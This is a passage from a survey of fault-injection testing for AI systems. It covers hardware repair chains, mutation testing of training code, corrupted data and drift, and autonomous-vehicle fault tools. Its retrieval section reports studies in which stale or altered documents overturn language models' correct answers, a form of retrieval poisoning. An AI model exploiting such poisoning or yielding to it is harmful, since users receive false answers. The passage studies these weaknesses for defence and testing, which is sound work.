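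Because 100,000 GPUs are rarely available for fault testing, Meta's engineers also emulated the cluster on ordinary processors, skipping the calculations but keeping the coordination between machines. In the emulation, an early version of the procedure that decides which replicas are healthy took nine seconds. The engineers reduced this to 0.7 seconds before the GPUs arrived, and the procedure later took the same time on the real hardware.

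### Planning tests across a self-healing system

Large operators automate much of their repair work. Sensors and chips produce signals, firmware (the software built into devices) passes them on, management software diagnoses the fault, and scheduling software removes the server from service or orders a repair. The chain can fail even when each of these four levels works correctly on its own.

*Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 72,550 repair tickets from four years of one AI computing platform at a very large operator. Of these tickets, 49% involved more than one level. Tickets that involved all four levels took an average of 36.5 days to resolve, compared with 5.5 days for tickets that involved only one.

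The researchers drew a graph of 22 parts of the system, with an edge between two parts if faults in both appeared together in at least 50 tickets. The platform's original test plan had 233 tests but exercised only 7 of the 34 edges (21%), because each test checked one level by itself, and more tests of the same kind would not have helped. Plans for two newer platforms, with 459 and 384 tests, exercised 24% and 25% of the edges.

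Their method chooses tests one at a time:

1. Combine each of six classes of fault with each point in the graph, which gives 132 possible tests for the first platform.
2. Score each test. Past frequency of the fault counts for 40%, the share of the system it could reach for 30%, and the share of its edges not yet covered for 30%.
3. Run the test with the highest score and mark the edges it has exercised.
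4. Add any unexpected path to the graph, recalculate the scores and repeat.

In simulation, choosing tests by score covered every edge after 10 tests on the first platform and after 12 and 9 on the two newer ones. Random choice from the same list typically needed 14 and 11 tests on the newer platforms, so the scoring contributed little of the improvement. Most of it came from including tests that cross levels.

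Full coverage here means coverage of the graph, and the graph's accuracy depends on the tickets and design documents used to build it. Two faults may appear in the same ticket by coincidence, and a kind of fault that has never occurred has no edge in the graph. The paper also reports 80,493 tickets for the most common pair of faults, which is more than the whole collection contains.

The strongest evidence comes from four faults that the team injected into real hardware on the newest platform. All four confirmed the predicted connections, and three exposed weaknesses that the graph had not predicted. When a faulty circuit board made some sensors disappear, the health checker raised no alarm because it examined only sensors that returned a reading. When the team simulated a coolant leak and an overheating GPU together, the management software recommended two separate repairs and did not connect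 them, although a leak can cause overheating. In the last test, the team altered a threshold so that the firmware reported a critical temperature on a cool server. The monitoring software accepted the report without checking it against the live sensor reading, so a single corrupted setting could start an automatic repair of a healthy machine.

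## Model faults planted in training code and settings, 2018 to 2026

A mistake in the training code can make a neural network faulty even when the hardware works correctly. A programmer may choose the wrong loss function, forget to scale the input, or set the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) a hundred times too low. In ordinary software, many such mistakes cause a crash or an obviously wrong result, but a network usually still trains and ends up somewhat less accurate. Because nobody knows what accuracy to expect, the mistake can go unnoticed. Mutation testing plants such faults to find out whether a test set would expose them.

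### Mutation testing in ordinary programs

In mutation testing, the tester makes a copy of a program, called a *mutant*, with one small change and runs the existing tests on it. Suppose a shop's program charges for delivery on orders below €50, and the mutant charges on orders of €50 or less. Tests with orders of €20 and €80 miss the change because both versions give the same result. A test with an order of exactly €50 detects it, or "kills" the mutant. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that the tests detect. Mills used seeded bugs to estimate how many real ones remained, whereas mutation testing uses them to grade the tests.

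The usual rules for creating mutants, known as *operators*, work badly on training code, which is short and consists mostly of library calls. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Mutation Operators for Deep Learning Systems*, Jahangirova and Tonella (2019) applied a standard mutation tool to five training programs and got 389 mutants. They excluded 68 that interfered with essential steps, such as training or saving the model, and another 176 failed to run. The test data detected only 50 of the remaining 145.

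### DeepMutation

*DeepMutation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) defines 16 operators for planting faults in neural networks. Eight act before training. Five of these alter the training data, for instance by changing labels, and the other three remove a layer, add a layer, or remove a layer's activation functions. The remaining eight alter the trained model, for example by adding noise to weights, blocking a neuron's output, swapping two neurons or disabling a whole layer.

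A mutant made before training requires a new training run, during which the network can partly adapt to the fault. Mutating a trained model takes only moments, but the network can't adapt to the change. Such changes are also less plausible as real mistakes, since programmers don't accidentally swap two neurons in a trained network.

The team tried the operators on three small image classifiers with between 108,000 and 1.1 million parameters. If one changed answer counted as detection, a large test set would detect almost every mutant, so they scored detection by class. For each mutant, they counted the classes in which at least one image went from right to wrong. If one mutant was detected in seven of ten classes and another in four, the score would be 11/20, or 55%. Test sets drawn evenly from all ten classes always scored higher than sets dominated by one class, as they should under a sensible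 measure of test quality.

On the third classifier, mutants made before training misclassified 17.2% of a set of test images that the original had classified correctly. This figure is harder to interpret because the original was only 78.3% accurate on test data, and a network like that would probably get some of those images wrong after retraining, even without a fault. Jahangirova and Tonella raised the general objection that DeepMutation's scores can change when someone merely retrains the original.

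### When a mutant counts as detected

Two training runs of the same code normally produce different networks, because training starts from random weights and often takes the data in random order. Jahangirova and Tonella therefore compared groups of runs. The tester trains the original and the mutant *n* times each and measures the accuracy of every network. The mutant counts as detected if the difference between the groups meets two conditions:

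1. It is statistically significant, with p below 0.05.
2. It is large enough compared with the normal variation between runs. The measure is Cohen's d, the difference between the two means divided by the pooled standard deviation.

The minimum d was 0.2 in the 2019 study. DeepCrime, a later tool, uses a minimum of 0.5 and runs each version 20 times. The following accuracies are invented, with only five runs per version to keep the arithmetic short.

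| Run | Original | Mutant A | Mutant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0% | 96.7% | 97.1% |
| 2 | 97.4% | 96.5% | 96.7% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| 4 | 96.8% | 96.4% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 97.1% | 96.9% | 97.0% |
| Mean | 97.1% | 96.7% | 97.0% |

For mutant A, the means differ by 0.4 points and the pooled standard deviation is 0.24, so d = 0.4/0.24 ≈ 1.7. A two-sample t-test gives p ≈ 0.03, so the mutant counts as detected. For mutant B, d = 0.1/0.22 ≈ 0.45 and p ≈ 0.5, so it does not count as detected. Comparing single runs could have led to the opposite conclusions, because mutant A's third run scored higher than the original's fourth, while mutant B's second run was 0.7 points below the original's second.

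With 20 runs in each group, any accuracy difference that meets DeepCrime's first condition, statistical significance, also meets its second, an effect size d of at least 0.5. The t-statistic equals d × √(n/2) for *n* runs per group, so significance at 20 runs requires a d of about 0.64. The second condition rules out additional differences only above about 32 runs.

A simpler rule would count any drop in accuracy above a fixed threshold as a detected fault. Jahangirova and Tonella compared this rule with the statistical one in a study of 23,760 mutants. In one test, they deleted a growing share of the zeros from the training data of a digit classifier. The statistical rule detected the change once 75% of the zeros were gone. The simpler rule, with a threshold of 1%, did not detect it until 99% were gone, and then in only 21 of 25 runs.

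### From invented faults to reported ones

Ma, Zhang and colleagues stated that their operators were not meant to simulate human mistakes. In *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019), Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues studied the mistakes people do make. They read 1,059 items from the code-hosting site GitHub and the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, and interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners. They sorted the faults into 92 types under five headings: the model, its training, the format of its inputs, the use of GPUs, and calls to the software library. They also surveyed 21 other developers about 15 categories of fault, and for 13 of those categories, at least half the developers had encountered such a fault.

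The interviews were essential because only 149 of the 1,059 written items concerned a fault specific to deep learning. The interviews yielded 226 relevant passages. People online mostly asked about data of the wrong shape, which tends to stop a program, while interviewees mentioned faults that let it run, such as missing data preparation, badly chosen network structures and too little training data. One interviewee had loaded data with its dimensions in the wrong order and never understood how the program ran.

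*DeepCrime* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella, 2021) turned this catalogue and two other bug studies into 35 operators, leaving out faults that always cause a crash. The accompanying tool implements 24 of them. It finds the relevant instruction in the training program, such as the one that sets the number of passes through the data, changes it and retrains the network. For settings with a continuous range, it repeatedly halves the range to find the smallest change that the tests can detect.

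The team used 13,400 training runs to try 670 settings on five systems, including a digit classifier, a film recommender and a simulated self-driving car. Most operators produced mutants that were detectable but not obvious. The main exception was replacing the loss function, which produced 12 of the 13 mutants that almost any input would expose.

The team also compared DeepCrime with DeepMutation++, an extension of DeepMutation that alters trained models. When they replaced the full test set with a deliberately weak one, DeepCrime's mutation score fell by 33% to 100%, depending on the system, while DeepMutation++'s fell by 3% to 27%. A good measure of test quality should fall sharply when the tests are this much weaker. But DeepMutation++ averages over single inputs while DeepCrime scores the test set as a whole, which may explain part of the gap.

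Developers cannot tell from a low score which tests to add. *DeepMetis* (2021) presents a tool that generates extra inputs aimed at the mutants, and these inputs increased detection by 63% on average.

### What the tests detect and what the operators miss

The table combines results for several common mistakes. The layer-removal results come from Jahangirova and Tonella's five systems, and the percentages come from DeepCrime, which used the training data as the test set.

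| Planted fault | How a tester plants it | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Missing layer | Delete the line that adds the layer | 18 of 45 removals |
| Wrong activation function | Substitute another one in a single layer | 0–56% of settings, by system |
| Learning rate too low | Reduce it step by step | 0–81% of settings |
| Wrong loss function | Substitute another one | 50–100% of settings |
| Missing normalisation | Delete the step that scales the inputs | No DeepCrime operator |
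| Stale version | Load an older saved model | No DeepCrime operator |

A mutant that no test detects may be harmless. In 27 of the 45 cases, removing the layer did not make the network measurably worse, so the layer may have been unnecessary. The learning-rate operator produced detectable mutants in four systems but none in a speaker-recognition system. Mutation scores from different systems are therefore hard to compare unless the tester first excludes changes that make no difference. For this reason, DeepCrime's score counts only mutants that the training data can expose.

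The lack of an operator for missing normalisation is more serious. Image programs commonly divide pixel values, which range from 0 to 255, by 255 so that the network receives numbers between 0 and 1. If the training code does this and the deployed code does not, the network receives inputs 255 times too large. Missing data preparation, which includes this mistake, was the most frequent fault in the 2019 taxonomy, with 33 mentions. The general-purpose mutation tool covered normalisation better, as ten of its 50 detected mutants changed how the program normalised its data.

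### Do the mutants resemble real bugs?

A test set that detects mutants is useful only if it also detects real faults. Mutation testing has traditionally relied on the *coupling effect*, the hypothesis that tests that catch simple faults will also catch complex ones. Studies of ordinary software support this hypothesis, but *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (2021) argues that the classical hypotheses of mutation testing do not carry over directly to machine learning.

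Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, tested the matter on 86 real faults, 67 in training programs and 19 in training data. For each fault they had a corrected version, from which they made mutants with DeepCrime and DeepMutation++. They trained the original, faulty and mutated networks five times each. For every test input *t*, they calculated how often the mutant got it wrong when the original got it right, p_M(t), and the same for the real fault, p_F(t). Two measures compare these profiles:

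coupling = Σ min(p_M, p_F) / Σ p_M

overlap = Σ min(p_M, p_F) / Σ max(p_M, p_F)

In another invented example, three images expose a mutant with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0, and the real fault with probabilities 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8. The per-image minimums add up to 0.6 and the maximums to 1.8. Coupling is 0.6/0.6 = 1, because every image exposes the fault at least as often as the mutant. Overlap is only 0.6/1.8 = 0.33, because the first image exposes the mutant less often than the fault, and the third never exposes the mutant.

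The real results followed a similar pattern. Most operators that act before training had a median coupling above 0.5, and the best reached about 0.6, but their median overlap was only 0.15 to 0.25. Mutants made before training did better than mutants of trained models, with the highest median coupling for 56 of the 86 faults and the highest overlap for 64. These counts include ties, but separate significance tests also favoured the mutants made before training.

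These figures may overstate the coupling between mutants and real faults, since any retrained network is likely to get some borderline images wrong, and a network with a real fault will often fail on the same ones. One of the operators ranked highest for coupling removes the validation data, which developers use to monitor training. In DeepCrime's original experiments, that change had no detectable effect on any of the five systems.

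In *TensorMutation*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2026) trained a second network to predict how a mistake in the training code would change a model's weights, so that a tester could make the mutant without retraining. They used 25,252 pairs of original and mutated models, built from 71 classifiers, and held back nine of the classifiers for testing. On 12 real faults, the second network's mutants had a median overlap of 0.181, compared with 0.130 for DeepCrime and 0.058 for DeepMutation++. As a control, random weight changes of the same size as the predicted ones reached 0.117. Only the second network's advantage over DeepMutation++ was statistically significant. With 12 faults, two of which had nearly useless test sets, the study could easily have missed a real difference, but it gives little reason to think that DeepCrime's mutants resemble real bugs much more than random weight changes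 do.

DeepCrime's mutants were also too mild. On the ten faults with enough data, the typical mutant caused about a quarter as many wrong answers as the real fault. This is partly by design, because the tool looks for barely detectable changes. The team also suspects that collections of real bugs favour conspicuous ones, which people are more likely to notice and report. DeepCrime also plants one mistake at a time, while real bugs often combine several. The 86 faults in the 2025 study received 151 category labels in total.

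A mutant meant to improve a test set should therefore be hard to detect, while one that stands in for real bugs should be as severe as they are. *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and colleagues, 2026) scores these two qualities separately and uses the scores to choose operator settings, which cut the number of mutants by up to 55.6% while keeping both qualities at typical levels. The reduction matters because retraining is slow. In one comparison that the *TensorMutation* paper cites, testing a single small digit classifier took more than 123 hours with DeepCrime, which retrains the model, and under 49 minutes with DeepMutation++, which mutates a trained one. However, *MuFF* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing mutants of trained models often behave differently from one training run to the next.

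### Language models and stale versions

None of these experiments planted a fault in the fine-tuning or serving code of a language model. Fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a new task, may need little enough compute to repeat 20 times on a small model, but nobody will train a frontier model from scratch 20 times to test one setting. Faults in serving code take much less compute to study because a tester can change a setting and ask the same questions again without retraining the model. Work on diagnosing such faults has begun. *Ekka* (2026), for example, deals with automatically diagnosing silent errors in language-model inference.

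A stale model version is among the easiest serving faults to plant. The tester leaves the old model running after an update and checks whether any alarm goes off. Accuracy on a fixed test set may be a poor way to detect the fault, because the old model was good enough to deploy and may differ from the new one only on recent material. Comparing the running model's identifier with the intended one is more reliable and takes a single request. This comparison would not catch the right model running with the wrong settings, such as an outdated input format, so the check has to cover the whole configuration.

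## Data faults in inputs, labels and retrieved documents, 2018 to 2026

A network with correct code and settings can still give wrong answers if its data is wrong. Faults can enter the data before training, in a live input from a user or sensor, or in a document that the system fetches while it answers. Testing a fault in training data requires retraining the model, usually several times. Testing a fault in live input requires only a trained model and a damaged copy of its test data. Testing a fault in a retrieved document doesn't require retraining either, but the fault can do harm only if the search finds the document and the model relies on it.

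| Point of entry | Operator | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Flipped label | A picture of a right-turn sign has the label "left turn" |
| | Duplicates | The same picture appears twice |
| | Removal | A cleaning script drops a tenth of the records |
| Live input | Missing value | A form arrives without the applicant's age |
| | Wrong unit | A duration arrives in milliseconds instead of seconds |
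| | Swapped columns | A program writes the surname into the city field |
| | Noise | A worn sensor adds random amounts to its readings |
| | Drift | The customers are now older than those in the training data |
| Retrieved documents | Stale record | A medical guideline is no longer in force |
| | Irrelevant document | The search returns a page on another subject |
| | Contradiction | An old and a new price list arrive together |

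Many fault operators apply at more than one point of entry; missing values, for example, also occur in training tables. A document that was already out of date in storage is a data fault, a false value that a tool produces is an integration fault, and a user's mistaken rating is a human-in-the-loop fault.

### What an injector has to specify

In *JENGA*, Schelter, Rukat and Biessmann (2021) describe a software library that corrupts the inputs of trained models. They had come across a model that used people's ages, some of which were missing. A software engineer who didn't know how the model worked had replaced the missing ages with zeros, so the model treated those people as toddlers.

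A JENGA test specifies a column, a type of fault, the share of rows to damage and a rule for choosing those rows. The library's scaling operator sets severity at random, multiplying values by 10, 100 or 1,000, but a user can write a version that always multiplies by 1,000 to imitate a mix-up between seconds and milliseconds. Share and severity are worth varying separately, because a slight error in half the rows may affect a model quite differently from a thousandfold error in 1% of them. The University of Helsinki's dpEmu, another fault injector, also handles text, time series and video.

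The rule for choosing rows comes from the statistics of missing data, which distinguishes three patterns:

- *Completely at random*: every row has the same chance of losing its value.
- *At random*: the chance depends on another column. Incomes might be missing only for customers of one branch. (The name is misleading, since these gaps are not random in the everyday sense.)
- *Not at random*: the chance depends on the missing value itself, as when people with high incomes leave the income field blank.

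JENGA applies these patterns to all its fault types, and so does *CURED* (2026), a demonstration tool for creating and repairing errors in tables.

An invented example shows why the pattern of missing data matters. A bank has 1,000 loan applicants, of whom 900 are employees earning €40,000 each and 100 are self-employed and earn €80,000 each. Its model approves everyone who earns more than €60,000, and its software replaces any missing income with the average of the known ones. One test deletes 10% of the incomes completely at random, which on average affects 90 employees and 10 self-employed applicants. The other test also deletes 100 incomes, but they are those of all the self-employed applicants, as could happen if their application form lost a field.

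| | Spread at random | Only the self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing incomes | 100 | 100 |
| Income the software fills in | €44,000 | €40,000 |
| Correct decisions, all applicants | 99% | 90% |
| Correct decisions, self-employed | 90% | 0% |

The first test would suggest that the bank can tolerate 10% missing values. In the second, the same share leads the bank to reject every self-employed applicant. Real faults often resemble the second case because they have a cause, such as a broken form or a single faulty sensor, that affects only some records.

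A tester with records of past faults can look for the pattern in them. In *MechDetect*, Jung, Chandler and colleagues (2025) train a classifier to predict which values in a column are missing. If it does no better than a classifier trained on shuffled gaps, they treat the gaps as completely random. If it does better, they train it again without that column, and a drop in performance suggests that the gaps depend on the missing values themselves. On 101 datasets with deliberately deleted values, the method identified the right pattern about 89% of the time. However, it requires the values behind the gaps, and with only the damaged tables it almost never recognised completely random gaps. *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques* (2025) instead trains language models to produce realistic faults by imitating the errors in real tables.

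### Wrong, repeated and missing training data

In *Understanding the Resilience of Neural Network Ensembles against Faulty Training Data*, Chan, Narayanan and colleagues (2021) injected faults into labelled image datasets with a tool that mislabelled, duplicated or deleted a random share of the images. They then trained seven different networks on the damaged data and also combined them into an *ensemble*, which gives the networks' most common answer. The table shows accuracy on undamaged test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and from a set of German traffic signs.

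| Fault in 30% of the training data | CIFAR-10, best single network | CIFAR-10, ensemble | Traffic signs, best single network | Traffic signs, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | 90.3% | 94.7% | 92.4% |
| Duplicates | 84.6% | 86.9% | 93.2% | 92.0% |
| Removal | 79.4% | 82.0% | 86.4% | 88.3% |
| Wrong labels | 72.7% | 79.9% | 89.0% | 91.6% |

Wrong labels did the most damage on CIFAR-10, but removing data did more damage than wrong labels on traffic signs. The best single network beat the ensemble on clean data, but the ensemble did better in five of the six faulty cases. The effect of duplicates does not always increase with their number. In some tests 30% duplicates did more harm than 50%, and duplicating 99% of a dataset is almost the same as training on all of it twice.

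The team's main measure was the *accuracy delta*, the share of test images that a network got right after clean training but wrong after faulty training:

accuracy delta = (right after clean training, wrong after faulty training) / (right after clean training)

This avoids penalising a network for images it could never classify. But as with the mutants made before training, part of the difference comes from ordinary variation between training runs. For the ensemble, the team counted only images that all seven clean networks had classified correctly. These are probably easier than average, so the accuracies in the table give a fairer comparison between the ensemble and single networks.

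After training with 30% wrong labels, a single network mistook a 70 km/h speed limit sign for a right-hand bend sign, but four of the seven networks still recognised it, so a majority vote would give the right answer. With 50% wrong labels, four of the seven were wrong, though each gave a different answer. A car could alert the driver when the networks disagree in this way. *The Fault in Our Data Stars* (Chan, Gujarati and colleagues, 2022) compared five safeguards and again found ensembles the most effective, followed by label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than certain of each label. Chan's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Building resilient ML applications using ensembles against faulty training data*, reaches the same conclusion about ensembles.

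These experiments choose wrong labels at random, which is a weakness because people are much more likely to mistake a cat for a dog than for a truck. Chan, Gujarati and colleagues (2025), in *ReMlX*, cite estimates that 20% of a well-known chest X-ray collection and about 6% of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, are faulty. They used software to find probable labelling mistakes in a dataset and injected more of the same kind. With 30% wrong labels among the traffic signs, the share of test images that all three networks in an ensemble got right fell from 79% to 58%. The share that only one got right rose from 3% to 12%, and in those cases a simple majority vote cannot give the right answer. The realism of the injected mistakes depends on how well the software finds the original ones, so the team checked samples by hand.

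In *Machine Learning Data Suitability and Performance Testing Using Fault Injection Testing Framework*, Rahal, Ahmed and Samuelsson (2023) present FIUL-Data, a framework that removes training data in fixed steps. It has two operators, called mutators, which are applied one at a time. One removes another 10% of the training records at each step until only 10% are left. The other does the same to a single class of records. They tested the framework on two chromatography datasets, of 876 and 870 records, describing short DNA-like molecules. Chromatography separates chemical compounds by how long each takes to pass through a column, and the models had to predict that time.

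On the first dataset, losing data barely affected gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees. Its R², the share of the variation in passage time that the model explains, stayed between 0.80 and 0.82 even with about 70 training records left. The R² of support vector regression, which fits a smooth function, was steady until 60% of the records were gone and then fell as low as 0.74. On the second dataset, both models maintained their performance until 70% of the records were gone.

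Thinning out one class gave erratic results. On the first dataset, gradient boosting reached its best R², 0.98, with only 30% of that class left. The researchers seem to have split the data into training and test sets after the thinning, which may have made the test easier. The study cannot show which faults are most harmful, because both mutators only remove records and neither adds wrong labels, noise or wrong units.

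There may be no general ranking of faults by how much damage they do. *Measuring the Sensitivity of Classification Models with the Error Sensitivity Profile* (2026) injected errors into two widely used datasets and tested 14 kinds of model. It argues that the same errors can be harmless to one model and damaging to another, which fits the different results for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs.

### Damaged and drifting live inputs

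The importance of the affected column can matter more than the number of missing values. Schelter and colleagues trained a model to predict from census-style data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then deleted between 1% and 99% of the values in one column at a time. Gaps in the type of employer had almost no effect, while gaps in marital status did the most harm. A placeholder, the most common value and a prediction from a second model were each the best way to fill the gaps in some cases. Clustered gaps were not always worse than random ones, and in the marital status column the model seemed to handle gaps more easily when the deletions depended on the values themselves.

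Since no way of filling gaps was reliable, the team also tested the checks meant to keep bad data from reaching a model. A program derived rules from clean data, for instance that a star rating must always be present and be a whole number. The team applied 250 random corruptions to the inputs of a model that predicts whether readers will find a video-game review helpful. It counted a corruption as harmful if the model's performance fell by more than 3%.

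| | Check raised an alarm | Check stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful corruption | 88 | 48 |
| Harmless corruption | 39 | 75 |

The checks caught 88 of 136 harmful corruptions, or 65%. One that multiplied the star ratings got through because the rules required whole numbers but set no upper limit. Others changed the review text, for which the program had generated no rules. These gaps are easy to close once someone knows about them. Of the 127 alarms, 39 were for corruptions that did little harm to the model, although they could still point to a real fault elsewhere in the software.

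For photographs, researchers have long shared a standard set of faults. In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur, fog and compression, to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Each kind comes in five levels of severity, which makes 75 damaged copies of the same test. The score for one kind of damage compares a model's share of wrong answers, W, with that of the older network AlexNet, added up over the five levels s:

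score = Σ W(model, s) / Σ W(AlexNet, s)

The average over all 15 kinds, as a percentage, is the *mean corruption error*. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a standard network at the time, scored about 77, and by 2023 the best large models scored around 30. Some of this progress may have occurred because newer models train on huge collections of web images, which already include many blurred and compressed pictures. For this reason, *LAION-C*, a test set from 2025, uses six unusual distortions instead.

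Drift is harder to inject because it develops over time. Yu and colleagues distinguish *data drift*, in which the inputs change, from *concept drift*, in which the right answer for the same input changes. They name two tools, scikit-multiflow and MOA, that can simulate sudden, gradual and incremental drift. Suppose the average age of a shop's customers rises from 30 to 50. In sudden drift, every customer after a certain moment comes from the older group. In incremental drift, the average itself moves through 31, 32 and so on. In gradual drift, the two groups mix, and the older one slowly takes over. MOA sets the chance that record number t comes from the new group to

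p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−4(t − t₀)/w)),

where t₀ is the midpoint of the change and w is its width. With t₀ = 10,000 and w = 1,000, the chance is 12% at record 9,500, 50% at record 10,000 and 88% at record 10,500. An alarm that compares each day with the day before may catch sudden drift but miss incremental drift. Checks on the inputs alone can miss concept drift altogether, because the inputs may look the same as before.

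### Stale, false and irrelevant documents

Many language-model systems search a collection of documents and put what they find into the model's input, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). This lets a model use information newer than its training data, but the documents can also be older than that data.

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had changed in medicine, law, software or the policies of online platforms. As in the airline test by He and colleagues, they first checked that each model could answer a question correctly without any document. If it could, they asked again with one outdated document. The document overturned 37% of the correct answers from a Qwen model and 30% of those from a Llama model. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted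 with their own knowledge, the shares rose to 75% and 66%.

The lower figures are better evidence of a weakness in the models, because the models given the stricter prompt were following an instruction. Many developers do give such instructions, however, and extensive knowledge does not protect a model. In a separate stress test, one outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers from GPT-5.5, a much stronger model.

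The team then kept the old document unchanged and varied only the supposed date of the question. The old answer was right for dates before the rules changed and wrong for later ones. The dates alone made little difference to the models' answers. When the prompt stated the date the old advice stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases and the larger Llama model in 47. This suggests that document stores should record when a text expires as well as when it was published. Ranking newer documents higher also helped, but only by 4.6 to 10 percentage points, and wrong dates could move the outdated text up the ranking.

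*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) altered names and numbers or inserted negations in up to three retrieved passages. The model, a small version of Llama 3.1, was instructed to answer only from the passages or reply "Not enough information".

| Passages altered | Correct answers lost | Answers containing the false value | Answers that declined to commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0% | 31.3% |
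| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

The top row covers runs in which the injector found nothing to alter, and its abstention rate is high because of an unusual mix of questions. With clean passages, the model abstained in only 12.2% of runs overall, which implies a rate of about 3% for the questions in the other rows. Altered passages therefore increased abstention much more than it appears from the table. Abstention did not mean that the model had noticed the fault, since it also declined to commit in more than half of the answers that contained a false value. The test had only 37 distinct questions, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

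Fasolino's experiment also shows how an injector can produce misleading results. When the injector was set to change a number in all three passages, it did so in only 6% of runs, because many passages had no number it could change. An earlier version calculated the number of passages to alter as max(1, ⌊3p⌋), where p is the requested share. That formula never gives zero, so the baseline, which was meant to be clean, contained a faulty passage. Fasolino withdrew several published conclusions as a result.

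Irrelevant documents can cause either abstention or wrong answers, depending on the instructions. When Fasolino supplied three true passages on other subjects, the model abstained in all 147 runs. When it had no passages and was allowed to use its own knowledge, it answered correctly in 83.7% of runs, compared with 77.6% with the clean passages. *FIDES* (2026) mixed random documents into the search results of another small Llama model. When half the documents were irrelevant, accuracy fell by 12.8 percentage points with the standard method and by 5.7 points with a method that uses the model's internal signals to decide how much to rely on the documents.

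Contradictory documents are a harder test because the model receives the right answer along with a conflicting one and has to choose between them. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) includes an exploratory test of records in an agent's memory, with 74 questions whose answers had changed. The prompt encouraged the model to reply "unknown" if in doubt.

| Records supplied | Current answer | Outdated answer | "Unknown" |
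|---|---|---|---|
| Current record | 28 | 0 | 46 |
| Current record and three unrelated ones | 39 | 0 | 34 |
| Old and current records | 11 | 16 | 45 |
| Old and current records and two unrelated ones | 9 | 27 | 38 |

The second and fourth rows make the best comparison because both have four records. Replacing one unrelated record with the outdated one cut current answers from 39 to 9, while "unknown" answers rose only from 34 to 38. Most of the lost answers became outdated ones. The researchers do not treat this run as their main evidence, because the prompt produced so many abstentions. One possible reason models rarely abstain over a contradiction is that they often fail to recognise it. In *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), the best models recognised only 40 to 44% of the conflicts between documents, and GPT-4.1 recognised 18.5%.

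Newer tests try to separate these effects more clearly. *RAGStress* (2026) varies the type and severity of damage to a document collection. The similarly named *RAG-Stress* (2026) changes one statement in the retrieved text, keeps the question and search index fixed, and counts how often the model repeats the false value.

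## Faults in self-driving cars and robots, 2018 to 2026

A self-driving car acts on its software's output, and each action changes what its sensors pick up next. Engineers call this cycle of sensing, planning and acting a *closed loop*. The image classifiers and language models in the earlier experiments usually stopped once they gave an answer. In a closed loop, later cycles can correct a fault, because a fresh camera frame soon replaces a bad one and the car can brake after a burst of speed. But a small fault can also lead to a crash, because the car keeps moving while its software recovers.

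Counting wrong outputs is a poor way to measure harm. A car may mistake a van for a lorry and still brake in time, or it may recognise everything correctly but half a second late and fail to brake in time.

### From one bad frame to a collision

In a hypothetical example, a car drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and its camera takes ten frames per second. A stopped vehicle comes into view 48 m ahead.

1. *Sensing.* The stopped vehicle appears in the first two frames. A fault corrupts the third, and the detector finds nothing in it.
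2. *Tracking.* To avoid braking for phantoms, the tracking software accepts a new object only after seeing it in three frames in a row. The bad frame restarts the count, so the software accepts the vehicle after 0.5 seconds instead of 0.2.
3. *Planning.* Until then, the planner assumes that the lane is empty and holds the speed. The car covers 10 m before it brakes, instead of 4 m.
4. *Braking.* A car with speed v and deceleration a needs v²/(2a) to stop. At 5 m/s², that is 20²/10 = 40 m.

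| | No fault | Third frame corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Distance left when braking starts | 44 m | 38 m |
| Distance needed to stop | 40 m | 40 m |
| Margin | 4 m | −2 m |

The car hits the stopped vehicle at about 16 km/h. The fault lasts only 0.1 seconds, but the tracking rule turns it into a 0.3-second delay. If the vehicle had first come into view 60 m away, the car would have stopped 10 m short of it despite the same fault. If the fault had come after the software had accepted the vehicle, the tracker could have estimated the vehicle's position from earlier frames, and the bad frame would probably have done no harm.

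### Early tests of whole driving systems

AVFI's developers first presented it at a workshop in 2018 as an early tool for injecting faults into a complete driving system. In *AVFI* (2019), Jha, Banerjee and colleagues used the tool with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, where a neural network drove a car using one front camera. The tool could alter sensor data, imitate hardware faults, delay or drop messages, and add noise to the network's weights.

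AVFI measured the whole drive, recording the share of trips completed on time, the traffic violations and accidents per kilometre, and the time between a fault and the violation it caused. Violations increased considerably when the team delayed the network's commands. One of the delays was 30 frames, or 2 s, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 28 m. A later tool from the same group, Kayotee, could also flip bits directly in the processors, according to the survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019).

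### DriveFI and the search for dangerous moments

The group's next tool, DriveFI, tested two industrial driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) report in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* that about 5,000 random injections over several weeks caused no safety hazards. They counted a hazard when the car came within a metre of an obstacle ahead or left its lane.

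Random bit flips in the graphics processors silently changed a command to the throttle, brakes or steering in 1.9% of cases, and the car recovered every time. Another 7.35% of the flips crashed or froze the software, and a backup system would have to handle those failures. Some flips made the software misclassify objects, in a few cases for up to eight frames in a row, but none of these mistakes changed a command.

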